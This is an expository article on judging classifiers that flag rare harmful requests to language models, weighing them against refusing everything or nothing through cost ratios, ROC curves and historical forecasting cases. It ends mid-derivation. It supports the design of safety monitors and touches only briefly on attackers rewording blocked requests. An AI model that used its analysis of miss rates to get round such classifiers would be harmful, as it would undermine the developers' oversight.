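# Judging Classifiers for Rare Harmful Requests Against Flagging Everything or Nothing

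## The problem of flagging rare harmful requests

Developers of large language models also run classifiers, which sort requests into harmful and harmless. These classifiers look for a narrow set of grave harms, such as help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and almost all requests are harmless. That rarity makes a classifier hard to judge. It is worth running only if it does better than both answering every request and refusing every request. But when harmful requests are rare, the obvious measure, how often the classifier is right, can rank a useful classifier below no classifier at all, a problem weather forecasters discovered in 1884.

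### What a classifier does with a request

Classifiers differ in what they take as input. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes several arrangements in its post *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Its first system had one classifier for users' prompts and another for the model's outputs. Anthropic later replaced both with a single classifier that reads the whole exchange, because an answer can look harmless without the question that prompted it. The newer design also includes a probe, a small classifier that works on the model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes on the way to its answer). The model computes these numbers anyway, so the probe adds very little computation.

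The classifier typically gives each input a score that is higher when harm looks more likely, and the system flags every input that scores above a threshold the developer sets. A lower threshold catches more of the harmful requests but also flags more of the harmless ones, and a higher threshold does the reverse. If the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap, any threshold will miss some harmful requests or flag some harmless ones.

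Flagging a request or an output means acting on it, by refusing to answer, passing the request to a less capable model (a fallback), or sending it to a person for review. In Anthropic's two-stage design, the probe screens all traffic and escalates suspicious exchanges to a stronger combination of classifiers, which makes the final decision. A first-stage alarm is not a flag in this sense because it only triggers the second check, so the first stage can raise many false alarms without annoying users. The error rates that matter to users are those of the two stages combined.

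### Four outcomes and two policies that need no classifier

In an invented example, a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier flags 90 of the harmful requests. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless requests, or about 1,000.

Each request ends in one of four ways. A harmful request that the classifier flags is a true positive, and one that it lets through is a false negative, or miss. A harmless request that it flags is a false positive, or false flag, and one that it lets through is a true negative. Five ratios describe the result:

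- The prevalence is the share of requests that are harmful: 100 in 1,000,000, or 0.01%.
- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful requests that the classifier flags: 90%.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless requests that it flags: 0.1%.
- The flag rate is the share of all requests that it flags, harmful or not: about 1,090 in 1,000,000, or 0.11%.
- The precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful: 90 out of about 1,090, or 8.3%.

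People often confuse precision with the true positive rate, but the two can differ greatly. Precision depends on the prevalence of harmful requests as well as on the classifier. If half the prompts in a test set are harmful, 99.9% of the same classifier's flags will be correct. That figure differs from the 8.3% only because the mix of requests is different.

The two policies that need no classifier are always-flag, which flags every request, and never-flag, which flags none. They are equivalent to setting a classifier's threshold below every score and above every score, respectively.

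| | Classifier | Never-flag | Always-flag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests flagged | 90 | 0 | 100 |
| Harmful requests missed | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| Harmless requests flagged | about 1,000 | 0 | 999,900 |
| Harmless requests let through | about 998,900 | 999,900 | 0 |
| Precision | 8.3% | undefined | 0.01% |
| Accuracy (share of decisions that are right) | about 99.90% | 99.99% | 0.01% |

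Flagging every request looks absurd across all of a model's traffic, since it amounts to switching the model off. It is less absurd in a narrower domain, such as questions about enhancing viruses, where harmful requests would be more common and a developer might seriously consider refusing every question. Any comparison with flagging everything or nothing therefore has to state which requests it covers.

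### Why accuracy misleads

The classifier in the example is less accurate than flagging nothing. In a million requests, flagging nothing makes 100 mistakes and the classifier makes about 1,010. The classifier catches 90 harmful requests that would otherwise be missed, which is what the developer wanted, but it also wrongly flags about 1,000 harmless ones. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, so the false flags outweigh the catches.

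A classifier is more accurate than never-flag only if it has more true positives than false positives, which means a precision above 50%. With 90 catches, the classifier in the example would have to falsely flag fewer than 90 of the 999,900 harmless requests, a false positive rate under 0.009%. Even a classifier that caught all 100 harmful requests would be less accurate than never-flag if it made 101 false flags.

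A precision of 8.3% can make the classifier look worse than it is. It means eleven false flags for every harmful request caught, but a flagged request is more than 800 times as likely to be harmful as one picked at random. Whether eleven false flags per catch is acceptable depends on how bad a false flag is compared with a miss, which the table doesn't show.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, trace this "accuracy paradox" to at least 1884. That spring, John Park Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, ran an experiment in tornado forecasting. Twice a day he studied the weather maps and declared whether conditions in each of 18 districts east of the Rocky Mountains were favourable for tornadoes, usually over the next eight hours. He counted a tornado forecast as right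 only if a funnel cloud passed clearly within the district during that period.

Finley published percentages of correct forecasts, most of them above 95%. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools the counts for March to May. Of Finley's 2,803 forecasts, 28 were hits, 72 were false alarms, 23 were misses and 2,680 were correct forecasts of no tornado, so 96.6% were right. If he had forecast "no tornado" every time, 98.2% would have been right.

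A month after Finley's article, a reader who signed only as "G." pointed out in a letter to *Science* that "an ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season" and still average 95%. G. proposed judging expert work by how much better it is than what someone who knows nothing of the subject would achieve. In September the geologist G. K. Gilbert made the objection at length, writing that Finley's "serious fallacy" was to treat forecasts of tornadoes and forecasts of no tornadoes as equally difficult, even though tornadoes are very rare. Beh (2024), in *Looking Into the i of the Storm*, suspects that Gilbert was "G.", but finds nothing in the literature to confirm it.

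Gilbert was right not to dismiss Finley's forecasts as worthless. If Finley had made his 100 tornado forecasts at random, he would have hit about two of the 51 tornadoes on average. He hit 28, which Ebert and Milne put at a little over 15 times the number expected by chance. The measure was at fault because it scored a skilled forecaster below an ignoramus who never predicted a tornado.

In his own fix, Gilbert first left out the correct forecasts of no tornado, which were easy to get right, and divided the hits by the sum of hits, false alarms and misses. That gave Finley 28 out of 123, or 0.228. Gilbert then subtracted the hits that random forecasting would have produced from both the numerator and the denominator, which lowered the score to 0.216.

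In 1888, the mathematician M. H. Doolittle disagreed with Gilbert about where the fallacy lay. Doolittle thought the mistake was to average the success rates of two different kinds of prediction, and that correcting such averages for chance "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent". His objection is a good reason to report a classifier's true positive rate and false positive rate separately, whatever single number one computes afterwards.

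### Peirce's two answers

The logician Charles Sanders Peirce replied to Gilbert in November 1884 with a two-page paper in *Science*, *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*. It makes two proposals, and the second matters more for classifiers.

For the first, Peirce imagined that two witnesses share the work of answering. An infallible witness answers a fraction *i* of the questions, always correctly. An ignorant witness answers the rest, and says "tornado" at some fixed rate *j* whatever the weather. When a tornado does come, the pair will have forecast it if the infallible witness had the question, or if the ignorant one had it and happened to say yes. When no tornado comes, only the ignorant witness can have raised the alarm. In the terms used for classifiers:

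$$\text{TPR} = i + (1-i)\,j \qquad\qquad \text{FPR} = (1-i)\,j$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves *i* = TPR − FPR. Finley forecast 54.9% of the tornadoes and raised a false alarm on 2.6% of the other occasions, so his score is 0.523. We would expect the same record if an infallible forecaster had answered 52% of the questions and a guesser had answered the rest. Always flagging and never flagging both score zero, because each gives the same answer whether or not the danger is real.

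| | Finley, 1884 | Invented classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prevalence | 1.8% | 0.01% |
| True positive rate | 54.9% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 2.6% | 0.1% |
| Precision | 28% | 8.3% |
| Accuracy | 96.6% | 99.90% |
| Accuracy of never forecasting or never flagging | 98.2% | 99.99% |
| Gilbert's score, corrected for chance | 0.216 | 0.082 |
| Peirce's score | 0.523 | 0.899 |

The last two rows rank Finley and the classifier differently. Finley does much better on Gilbert's score, because the classifier's false flags far outnumber its catches. The classifier does much better on Peirce's score, because its false flags are a tiny share of the harmless requests. Ebert and Milne argue that Peirce's is the only skill score in the literature adequate for rare and severe events.

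Peirce's score has a strong claim as a measure of skill, but it has a serious weakness as a guide to whether a classifier is worth running or where to set its threshold. The weight it gives a false flag depends on how rare harmful requests are, not on how much harm they could do. In the example, with 100 harmful requests and 999,900 harmless ones, each catch adds 1/100 to the score and each false flag subtracts 1/999,900, so one catch offsets 9,999 false flags. Suppose the developer lowers the threshold until the classifier catches 92 harmful requests and falsely flags 1% of the harmless ones. Peirce's score rises from 0.899 to 0.91, with two more catches and about 9,000 more false flags. That change may be worthwhile if the harm is a weapon of mass destruction and not if it is a rude limerick, but the score is the same in both cases.

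Peirce's second proposal puts the price in openly. He gave an expression for the average profit per prediction, which credits each hit with a gain and charges each false alarm with a loss. Murphy thinks it may be the first mathematical treatment of the economic value of weather forecasts. In the notation of *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a medical paper on breast irradiation, it is

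$$B = \frac{p \cdot TP - l \cdot FP}{N}$$

where *p* is the profit from a true positive, *l* is the loss from a false positive, *TP* and *FP* are the numbers of each, and *N* is the number of cases. A policy of never forecasting a tornado makes no hits and no false alarms, so its *B* is zero. Finley's 28 hits and 72 false alarms come out above zero if a hit was worth more than about 2.6 false alarms. Whether it was depends on what people could do with a few hours' notice and on how much a needless alarm upset them. Forecasts that beat silence for a farmer with a storm cellar could fail to do so for someone with nowhere to go.

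In 1890 a writer named Nichols argued, in a passage that Murphy quotes at length, that the greater the benefit of a correct warning relative to the harm of a false one, the lower the probability needed to justify issuing it. A probability too low to support an ordinary weather forecast may be enough for a tornado warning. For a classifier, this means that the right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and that a developer can reasonably flag requests that are probably harmless.

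### What a judgement needs

Peirce's formula uses the numbers of true and false positives. Both depend on the prevalence of harmful requests, and each also depends on the classifier's corresponding true or false positive rate. Comparing a classifier with always-flag and never-flag therefore requires knowing its error rates, the prevalence, and how bad each kind of mistake is.

Error rates, prevalence and costs are all hard to estimate. Measuring error rates requires requests already known to be harmful or harmless, and measuring small rates requires many of them. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a test with 1,000 harmless prompts will produce one false flag on average. Prevalence is harder still, because misses often go unrecorded. Finley relied on more than 800 reporting stations and admitted that they could not cover his districts, so some of his forecasts of no tornado that were counted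 as correct may have been wrong because nobody reported the tornado. Similarly, a developer's reviewers can go through the 1,090 flagged requests in the example and find the 90 harmful ones, but the 10 misses are among almost a million requests that nobody examined. Costs are hard to estimate because a needless refusal and a successful request for help with a weapon have no common market price, and people's estimates can differ by large factors.

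The fourth requirement has no counterpart in Finley's problem. Forecasting a tornado does not change its course, but a person whose request the classifier blocks can reword it and try again. How attackers respond therefore affects both the error rates and the number of harmful requests. Even if each attempt had only an independent 10% chance of getting past the classifier, someone who made seven attempts would more likely than not get through.

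## When a classifier beats flagging everything and flagging nothing

A developer who knows the classifier's error rates, the prevalence of harmful requests, and how much harm each kind of error does can compare the classifier with always flagging and never flagging by adding up the expected harm from each. The classifier beats both when the harm of a missed harmful request, divided by the harm of a false alarm, lies between two limits set by the error rates and the prevalence.

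### Adding up the costs

Take the cost of flagging one harmless request as the unit, and let flagging mean refusing for now. Missing one harmful request costs *R* units, where *R* is the cost ratio, and correct decisions cost nothing. If π is the prevalence, the average cost per request under each policy is

$$C_{\text{never}} = \pi R$$

$$C_{\text{always}} = 1-\pi$$

$$C_{\text{classifier}} = \pi\,(1-\text{TPR})\,R + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}$$

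Over the million requests of the running example, never-flag costs 100*R*, always-flag costs 999,900, and the classifier costs 10*R* plus about 1,000.

| Cost ratio | Never-flag | Always-flag | Classifier | Cheapest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 999,900 | 1,010 | Never-flag |
| 100 | 10,000 | 999,900 | 2,000 | Classifier |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 999,900 | 101,000 | Classifier |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 999,900 | 10,001,000 | Always-flag |

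If missing a harmful request is only as bad as refusing a harmless one, flagging nothing does best, as it did on accuracy, which also treats the two mistakes as equally bad. If a miss is 1,000,000 times as bad, flagging everything beats the classifier, because the classifier's ten misses are together ten times as bad as refusing every harmless request.

### The two break-even points

The classifier is cheaper than never-flag when

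$$\pi R > \pi\,(1-\text{TPR})\,R + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}$$

Subtracting the cost of the classifier's misses from both sides leaves

$$\pi\,\text{TPR}\,R > (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}$$

The left side is the harm that the catches prevent and the right side is the cost of the false flags. Dividing by π × TPR gives the lower break-even:

$$R > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\times\frac{\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}}$$

The first fraction is the odds against harm, the number of harmless requests for each harmful one, which is 9,999 in the example. The limit is therefore 9,999 × 0.001 / 0.9, or about 11. This is also the number of false flags per catch, which made the classifier's precision look poor. Those false flags are worth accepting if a miss is more than about eleven times as bad as a false flag.

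Against always-flag, the condition is

$$1-\pi > \pi\,(1-\text{TPR})\,R + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}$$

Subtracting the cost of the false flags from both sides leaves the harmless requests that the classifier lets through on the left, and the cost of its misses on the right:

$$(1-\pi)(1-\text{FPR}) > \pi\,(1-\text{TPR})\,R$$

so that

$$R < \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\times\frac{1-\text{FPR}}{1-\text{TPR}}$$

In the example this is 9,999 × 0.999 / 0.1, or about 99,890. For each harmful request it misses, the classifier answers about 99,890 harmless ones that always-flag would have refused. The useful range, in which the classifier beats both trivial policies, runs from about 11 to about 99,890.

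Halving the false positive rate halves the lower limit on the cost ratio, to 5.6, and barely changes the upper limit. Raising the true positive rate to 95%, which halves the misses, doubles the upper limit to about 199,780 but only reduces the lower limit from 11.1 to 10.5. For the gravest harms, the miss rate therefore determines whether the classifier beats flagging everything, and a very low false positive rate can't make up for too many misses. At a cost ratio of 1,000,000, the classifier needs a true positive rate above about 99.0% to beat flagging everything, even if it makes no false flags. One miss then counts as much as 1,000,000 false flags, slightly more than refusing all 999,900 harmless requests, so the classifier must average less than one miss per hundred harmful requests.

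That comparison assumes that each false flag does the same harm, however many there are. This is doubtful for a general-purpose model. A user who gets one needless refusal in a thousand requests will probably stay, but a model that refuses everything has no users, which harms its developer more than many small annoyances added together. The upper limit is more believable in a narrow domain, where people refused on one subject can still use the model for everything else.

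The equations also leave out the cost of running the classifier. Suppose checking a request costs a thousandth as much as a false flag. Checking a million requests then costs as much as 1,000 false flags, which doubles the lower limit to about 22 and reduces the upper limit by only about 100.

### From cost ratios to probabilities

Real decisions have more than two costs. Refusing a harmful request may still use up a reviewer's time, for instance. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, starts from four costs, one for each combination of decision and truth, and shows that only one number derived from them affects the best decision. In the terms used here, that number is

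$$R = \frac{c(\text{answer, harmful}) - c(\text{flag, harmful})}{c(\text{flag, harmless}) - c(\text{answer, harmless})}$$

Elkan requires both differences to be positive. If flagging a harmful request does no good, perhaps because the person can find the same answer in a library, flagging nothing is best, however good the classifier is. If flagging a harmless request does no damage, flagging everything is best.

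Assigning zero cost to correct decisions is safe only when comparing policies on the same requests. Elkan gives the example of a data set on German bank customers, with published costs of 1 for refusing a good borrower, 5 for lending to a bad one and 0 for a correct decision. Refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same money whether the applicant is good or bad, so both refusals should have the same cost. This error doesn't change which loans the bank should refuse, since the cost ratio is 5 either way, but it distorts comparisons between different groups of applicants. Comparing a classifier's total costs from one month to the next could mislead a developer in the same way if the mix of requests had changed.

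For a single request with probability *q* of being harmful, answering costs *qR* on average and flagging costs 1 − *q*. Flagging is better when *qR* > 1 − *q*, which means when

$$q > \frac{1}{1+R}$$

The right side is the threshold probability. At a cost ratio of 100 it is just under 1%, so the developer should refuse some requests that are almost certainly harmless. Elkan makes the same point about a bank that declines a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

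The useful range can also be expressed in terms of the threshold probability. In the example, 8.3% of flagged requests are harmful (the precision), as are about 0.001% of unflagged requests, or 10 in 998,910. Following the classifier makes sense only if the threshold probability lies between these two percentages. If it is above 8.3%, even the flagged requests are too likely to be harmless, and the developer should answer every request. If it is below 0.001%, even the unflagged requests are too dangerous to answer, so the developer should flag everything. Converting the two percentages into cost ratios gives 11 and 99,890 again.

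Probabilities are useful here only if they hold for real traffic. A classifier trained on data in which half the prompts are harmful will overestimate the probability of harm. Elkan's correction, written in odds, multiplies the classifier's odds of harm by the odds of harm in real traffic and divides by the odds in the training data. An estimate of 99% from balanced training data is odds of 99 to 1. With one harmful request per 9,999 harmless ones, those odds become 99 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.98%. At a cost ratio of 100, a request that the classifier called 99% likely to be harmful would not quite be worth flagging. The correction assumes that harmful and harmless requests each look the same in training as in use, and that only their proportions differ.

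The cost ratio can also vary between requests. In Elkan's card example, approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it, and declining a payment gains $20 if it was fraudulent and loses $20 if it was not. So the bank should decline a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above 4%. A developer who uses one average cost ratio for all harmful requests assumes that the requests the classifier misses are, on average, as harmful as those it catches. If the ten missed requests in the example come from trained chemists and the 90 caught ones from curious teenagers, the classifier catches 90% of the harmful requests but may prevent very little of the harm.

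### What prevalence changes

Prevalence enters both break-even formulas through the odds against harm, so a change in prevalence moves both ends of the useful range by the same factor. Dividing the upper limit by the lower one cancels the odds:

$$\frac{R_{\text{upper}}}{R_{\text{lower}}} = \frac{\text{TPR}\,(1-\text{FPR})}{\text{FPR}\,(1-\text{TPR})}$$

For the invented classifier this ratio is 8,991 at every prevalence.

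| Prevalence | Odds against harm | Useful range of cost ratios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 0.11 to 989 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 | 11 to 99,890 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 999,999 | 1,111 to 9,989,990 |

A developer can therefore use a fixed test set to measure how wide the range is, but not where it lies. If the developer underestimates prevalence by a factor of 100, both limits come out 100 times too high. A cost ratio of 5,000 is inside the range whether one request in 10,000 is harmful or one in 1,000,000. If one in 100 is harmful, as might happen in a narrow domain, the same ratio is far above the range, and refusing everything is better than using the classifier.

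### The same result as a picture

Engineers and doctors have long drawn this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The horizontal axis is the false positive rate and the vertical axis is the true positive rate, so a classifier with a fixed threshold is a single point, here (0.001, 0.9). Flagging nothing is the point (0, 0) at the bottom left, and flagging everything is the point (1, 1) at the top right. Flagging at random gives a point on the diagonal between them. Peirce's score, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, is a point's height above that diagonal.

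Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, add costs to this picture. Two points on the plane have the same expected cost if the line joining them has the slope

$$m = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi R}$$

which is the odds against harm divided by the cost ratio. Each combination of prevalence and costs gives a family of parallel lines, and lines further towards the top left have lower costs. In one of their illustrations harmless cases outnumber harmful ones by five to one. The slope is 5 if the two errors cost the same, and 1/5 if a miss costs 25 times as much as a false alarm. Steep lines favour cautious classifiers near the bottom left, and shallow lines favour those that flag more.

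The invented classifier beats both corners if the slope of the cost lines is between the slopes of the two lines that connect it to those corners. The line from never-flag to the classifier has a slope of 0.9/0.001, or 900. The line from the classifier to always-flag has a slope of 0.1/0.999, or about 0.1001. Dividing 9,999 by these slopes gives the limits of about 11 and 99,890.

This analysis is most useful when the developer can adjust the threshold. The lower threshold from the earlier comparison, with a true positive rate of 92% and a false positive rate of 1%, adds about 4,500 false flags for each extra harmful request it catches, so it is better than the higher threshold only if the cost ratio exceeds 4,500. It also raises the cost ratio above which refusing everything is better, from 99,890 to about 123,740. With both settings available, the developer should use the higher threshold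 at cost ratios from 11 to 4,500 and the lower one from 4,500 to 123,740.

Ranking by Peirce's score is equivalent to drawing cost lines with a slope of 1. It favours the lower threshold, which would be the wrong setting at a cost ratio of 1,000.

Provost and Fawcett draw a boundary, the convex hull, over the top left of all the available points, including the corners for flagging everything and flagging nothing. A setting below the hull never has the lowest expected cost, whatever the error costs and the prevalence. Suppose a third threshold gave a true positive rate of 90.5% at a false positive rate of 0.5%. The developer could do better by choosing at random between the two original thresholds for each request, using the lower one 44% of the time. That mixture also falsely flags 0.5% of harmless requests, but it catches 90.9% of harmful ones. A developer who only wants to minimise expected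 cost doesn't need to mix settings, because one of the two always has an expected cost at least as low as the mixture's. Mixing can help a developer who has to keep the false positive rate under a cap that falls between the rates of two settings.

With a continuous score, the developer lowers the threshold until the slope of the ROC curve falls to the slope of the cost lines. At that point, catching one more harmful request requires exactly *R* more false flags. A request that scores exactly at the threshold therefore has a 1/(1+*R*) probability of being harmful, which agrees with Elkan's rule. This condition is stricter than the one for the useful range, which concerns the average harm rates among flagged and unflagged requests, so a classifier can beat both flagging everything and flagging nothing even with a badly chosen threshold.

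### Why rarity makes the trivial policies hard to beat

Drummond and Holte, in *Severe Class Imbalance*, argue that better learning algorithms often can't make a classifier useful when one class is very rare. They compare a classifier's misclassification cost with that of flagging everything or flagging nothing, whichever is lower, and measure the share of that cost the classifier removes. In their main demonstration, the scores of the two classes follow overlapping normal distributions and the classifier is optimal for those scores. When the classes and costs are balanced, it has a 10% error rate and removes 80% of the cost. At an imbalance of about 10 to 1 it removes half, and at about 50 to 1 only a quarter. With fatter-tailed distributions the benefit disappears sooner, at about 8 to 1 in the worst case they show.

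Drummond and Holte's imbalance combines rarity with cost, so this result does not rule out a useful classifier for requests that are harmful one time in 10,000. Their imbalance is the slope *m* from the ROC plane, which is 9,999/*R* in the example. A cost ratio *R* of 1,000 reduces the imbalance from 9,999 to 1 to about 10 to 1, and a ratio near 10,000 restores balance. They note that offsetting an imbalance of 100 to 1 takes a cost difference of similar size, which may exist where a missed alarm has major consequences. One of them had worked on predicting wheel failures on trains, which are rare but can cause very costly accidents.

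The invented classifier also loses its advantage much more slowly than Drummond and Holte's, because its false positive rate is 0.1%. It removes 89% of the trivial policy's cost at 10 to 1 and 85% at 50 to 1. Its share falls to 40% at 500 to 1, which corresponds to a cost ratio of 20, and to nothing at 900 to 1. Drummond and Holte explain that a classifier withstands imbalance only if a large fraction of each class falls in regions that contain almost none of the other. They tried a standard decision-tree program on ten public data sets, and only one, on chess endgames, had such regions across nearly all the data. We would have to measure whether requests to a language model resemble the chess data. This seems plausible for most harmless traffic, since a request to shorten a cover letter looks nothing like a request for a nerve agent, but less plausible for questions from working biologists.

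A large cost ratio leads to more false alarms. In *Learning to Live With False Alarms* (2005), Drummond and Holte conclude that if rare events are costly, users have to tolerate many false alarms even if they dislike them. They also conclude that learning algorithms can do little if the events are rare but not very costly.

Their other remedy is to change what the classifier classifies. An engineer could predict a failure anywhere on the axle or the whole car instead of the failure of one wheel. Fawcett and Provost, in earlier work on phone fraud, classified days of phone use instead of single calls. A developer could similarly classify accounts instead of requests. Suppose the million requests come from 20,000 accounts, and the 100 harmful ones from 20 of those accounts. The odds against harm fall from 9,999 to 999. But on average, blocking a harmless account now refuses 50 requests, and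 missing a harmful account lets through five harmful requests. If costs simply add up, the cost ratio also falls to a tenth, which cancels the fall in the odds. Classifying accounts helps if the classifier makes fewer errors when given more of a person's behaviour, or if flagging an account costs less than refusing all its requests.

### Precedents in intrusion detection

Computer security met the same problem in the 1990s with intrusion detection systems, which monitor a network or a computer's logs and raise an alarm when activity looks like a break-in. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson imagines a small installation that produces 1,000,000 log records and suffers two intrusions a day. Each intrusion affects about ten records, so he groups the records into 100,000 events, two of them intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would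 need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At that same rate, a detector that caught a more realistic 70% of intrusions would have 58% of its alarms be real. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, there would be 100 false alarms a day, and about 2% of alarms would be real.

Axelsson concludes that false alarms are the limiting factor for a detector. Several of the published systems he reviewed had false positive rates ten to a thousand times higher than his scenario allows. His conclusion assumes that a security officer will start ignoring alarms once about half of them are false, which he supports with studies of operators in power stations and factories. If we consider only the relative harm of misses and false alarms, the 2% precision is not obviously bad. The odds against an intrusion are 49,999 to 1, so a detector that catches every intrusion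 with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 is better than no detector if a miss is more than 50 times as harmful as a false alarm. Requiring half of all alarms to be real would follow from the equations if a miss and a false alarm were equally harmful.

The officer's patience still matters, because dismissing half of all alarms unread cuts a true positive rate of 90% to an effective 45%. The same problem affects flags sent to human reviewers but not automatic refusals.

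*Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ulvila and Gaffney, 2003) derives the same two break-evens as above and also solves them for prevalence instead of the cost ratio. Its example uses a detector modelled on one from a 1998 evaluation sponsored by DARPA, the US military research agency, and assumes that a missed intrusion costs 500 times as much as a false alarm. The detector is worth following only if between about 1 in 15 million and about 1 in 141 sessions are intrusions. Below that range, the administrator should ignore every alarm, and above it, the administrator should treat every session as an intrusion.

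The traffic in the DARPA evaluation was in between, with 43 intrusion attempts in 660,000 sessions. At that rate, the best setting catches 72% of intrusions with 15 false alarms per 100,000 sessions, and its expected loss is equivalent to 0.009 false alarms per session. The expected loss would be about 0.033 for never responding and almost 1 for always responding. The detector thus removes over 70% of the loss from never responding, even though it misses more than a quarter of the intrusions.

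Ulvila and Gaffney advise against ranking detectors by the area under the ROC curve because it leaves out costs and prevalence. This objection is especially strong for rare harms. If a developer would never accept a false positive rate above 1%, then 99% of the ROC plot's horizontal axis covers thresholds the developer would never use.

They also show that adding a second detector with the same error rates would reduce the expected cost on the DARPA traffic to less than a third of the cost with one detector, if the two err independently. The administrator would respond when either detector raises an alarm. If intrusions were much rarer, it would be better to respond only when both do. Independence is a strong assumption for classifiers that read the same text, since wording that causes one to miss a harmful request may well cause the other to miss it too.

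### When flagging means a weaker answer

So far a flag has meant a refusal. If it means a fallback instead, a harmless user loses a share *a* of the answer's value, and the weaker model prevents a share *b* of the harm from a harmful request. Keeping the cost of refusing a harmless request as the unit, the three policies cost

$$C_{\text{never}} = \pi R$$

$$C_{\text{always}} = \pi\,(1-b)\,R + (1-\pi)\,a$$

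$$C_{\text{classifier}} = \pi\,(1-b\,\text{TPR})\,R + (1-\pi)\,a\,\text{FPR}$$

The same steps as before lead to

$$\frac{a}{b}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}} \;<\; R \;<\; \frac{a}{b}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{1-\text{FPR}}{1-\text{TPR}}$$

Using a fallback multiplies both limits by *a*/*b*. If the fallback takes away 20% of the answer's value for a harmless user and prevents 80% of the harm, this factor is 0.25, and the useful range falls to about 2.8 to 24,970. A smaller *a*/*b* makes the classifier worth running for milder harms, but it also lowers the cost ratio at which the developer should stop sorting requests and give everyone the weaker model. At a cost ratio of 50,000, a developer who can only refuse should use the classifier, while one who can only fall back should apply the fallback to every request in the domain.

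A developer who can do both has better options. The flagged and unflagged piles can get different treatment, and for each pile the cheapest of the three actions (answering, falling back and refusing) depends on the cost ratio:

| Cost ratio | Flagged requests | Unflagged requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 2.8 | Answer | Answer |
| 2.8 to 44 | Fallback | Answer |
| 44 to 24,970 | Refuse | Answer |
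| 24,970 to about 399,560 | Refuse | Fallback |
| Above about 399,560 | Refuse | Refuse |

The classifier now affects what happens at every cost ratio from 2.8 to about 399,560, a wider range than either action gives alone. Above 24,970, it determines which requests get a weak answer and which get none.

Falling back can be the best action only if the weaker model prevents a larger share of the harm than the share of value it destroys. If it takes away 20% of the value to harmless users and prevents only 10% of the harm, falling back is never the best of the three actions for either pile, however harm is weighed against value. The value of a fallback therefore depends on how much worse the weaker model is at the dangerous task in particular, which a developer can't learn from general test scores.

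### Sending uncertain requests to review

Human review is another middle course. The classic treatment, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), concerns pattern recognition systems that may decline to decide. Chow's rule, in its usual form, withholds a decision whenever the most probable class has a probability below 1 − *t*, for a chosen *t*. With two classes, the system treats a case as harmless if its probability of harm is below *t*, treats it as harmful if that probability is above 1 − *t*, and sends everything in between to a human reviewer.

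Those thresholds are symmetric because the rule treats the two errors as equally bad. With unequal costs they are not. Let a review cost *k* times as much as refusing a harmless request, and suppose for the moment that the reviewer is always right. Answering a request with probability *q* of harm costs *qR* on average, refusing it costs 1 − *q*, and reviewing it costs *k*. Review is cheapest when

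$$\frac{k}{R} < q < 1-k$$

At a cost ratio of 1,000, with a review half as costly as a needless refusal, the developer should answer requests with less than a 0.05% chance of being harmful, refuse those with more than a 50% chance, and review the rest. In the example, 8.3% of the flagged requests are harmful, so if the classifier gives no finer scores, all of them should go to review. Reviewing them costs about 545 units, against 1,000 for refusing them. If a review costs more than a needless refusal, no request is worth reviewing, because refusing it would be cheaper even if it were harmless.

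Reviewers also miss some harmful requests. Suppose the reviewer never refuses a harmless request but lets through 5% of the harmful ones. The expected loss from a review is then *k* + 0.05*qR*. The lower threshold hardly moves, but the upper one drops from 50% to just under 1%. The developer should now refuse flagged requests without review, because the expected harm from the reviewer's misses outweighs the needless refusals that review would prevent. When the harm is grave, review is better suited to requests that the system would otherwise answer than to those it would otherwise refuse.

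The two thresholds can also be set from the ROC curve. *On optimal reject rules and ROC curves* (2005) connects Tortorella's method for doing this with a generalised version of Chow's rule. Each threshold corresponds to its own slope on the curve. In the example with a perfect reviewer, the slope is about 5 for the threshold between answering and reviewing, and 9,999 for the one between reviewing and refusing.

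Both thresholds rely on the classifier's probability estimates. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, show that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when those estimates contain errors, and they propose a separate threshold for each class. For rare harms, these errors are hardest to detect near the boundary between answering and reviewing. At a threshold of 0.05%, a developer would have to label thousands of requests scoring near it to learn whether the true rate of harmful requests there was 0.05% or 0.1%.

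## Comparing classifiers when the costs are known only within a range

A developer may know only that a missed harmful request is between 100 and 1,000,000 times as bad as a false flag. The invented classifier beats both trivial policies at cost ratios from about 11 to 99,890, which covers most of that range but not the top. Choosing between two classifiers is harder, because one may be better at a ratio of 1,000 and the other at 10,000. Doctors and weather forecasters handle this by plotting performance at every plausible ratio. A single summary score is a poor substitute because it builds in a weighting of the two errors, often one that no developer would choose.

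### Net benefit

So far the unit of cost has been one false flag. Net benefit uses one catch as the unit instead. Compared with never-flag, the classifier saves

$$C_{\text{never}} - C_{\text{classifier}} = \pi\,\text{TPR}\,R - (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}$$

per request. Dividing by *R* converts this saving from false flags into catches:

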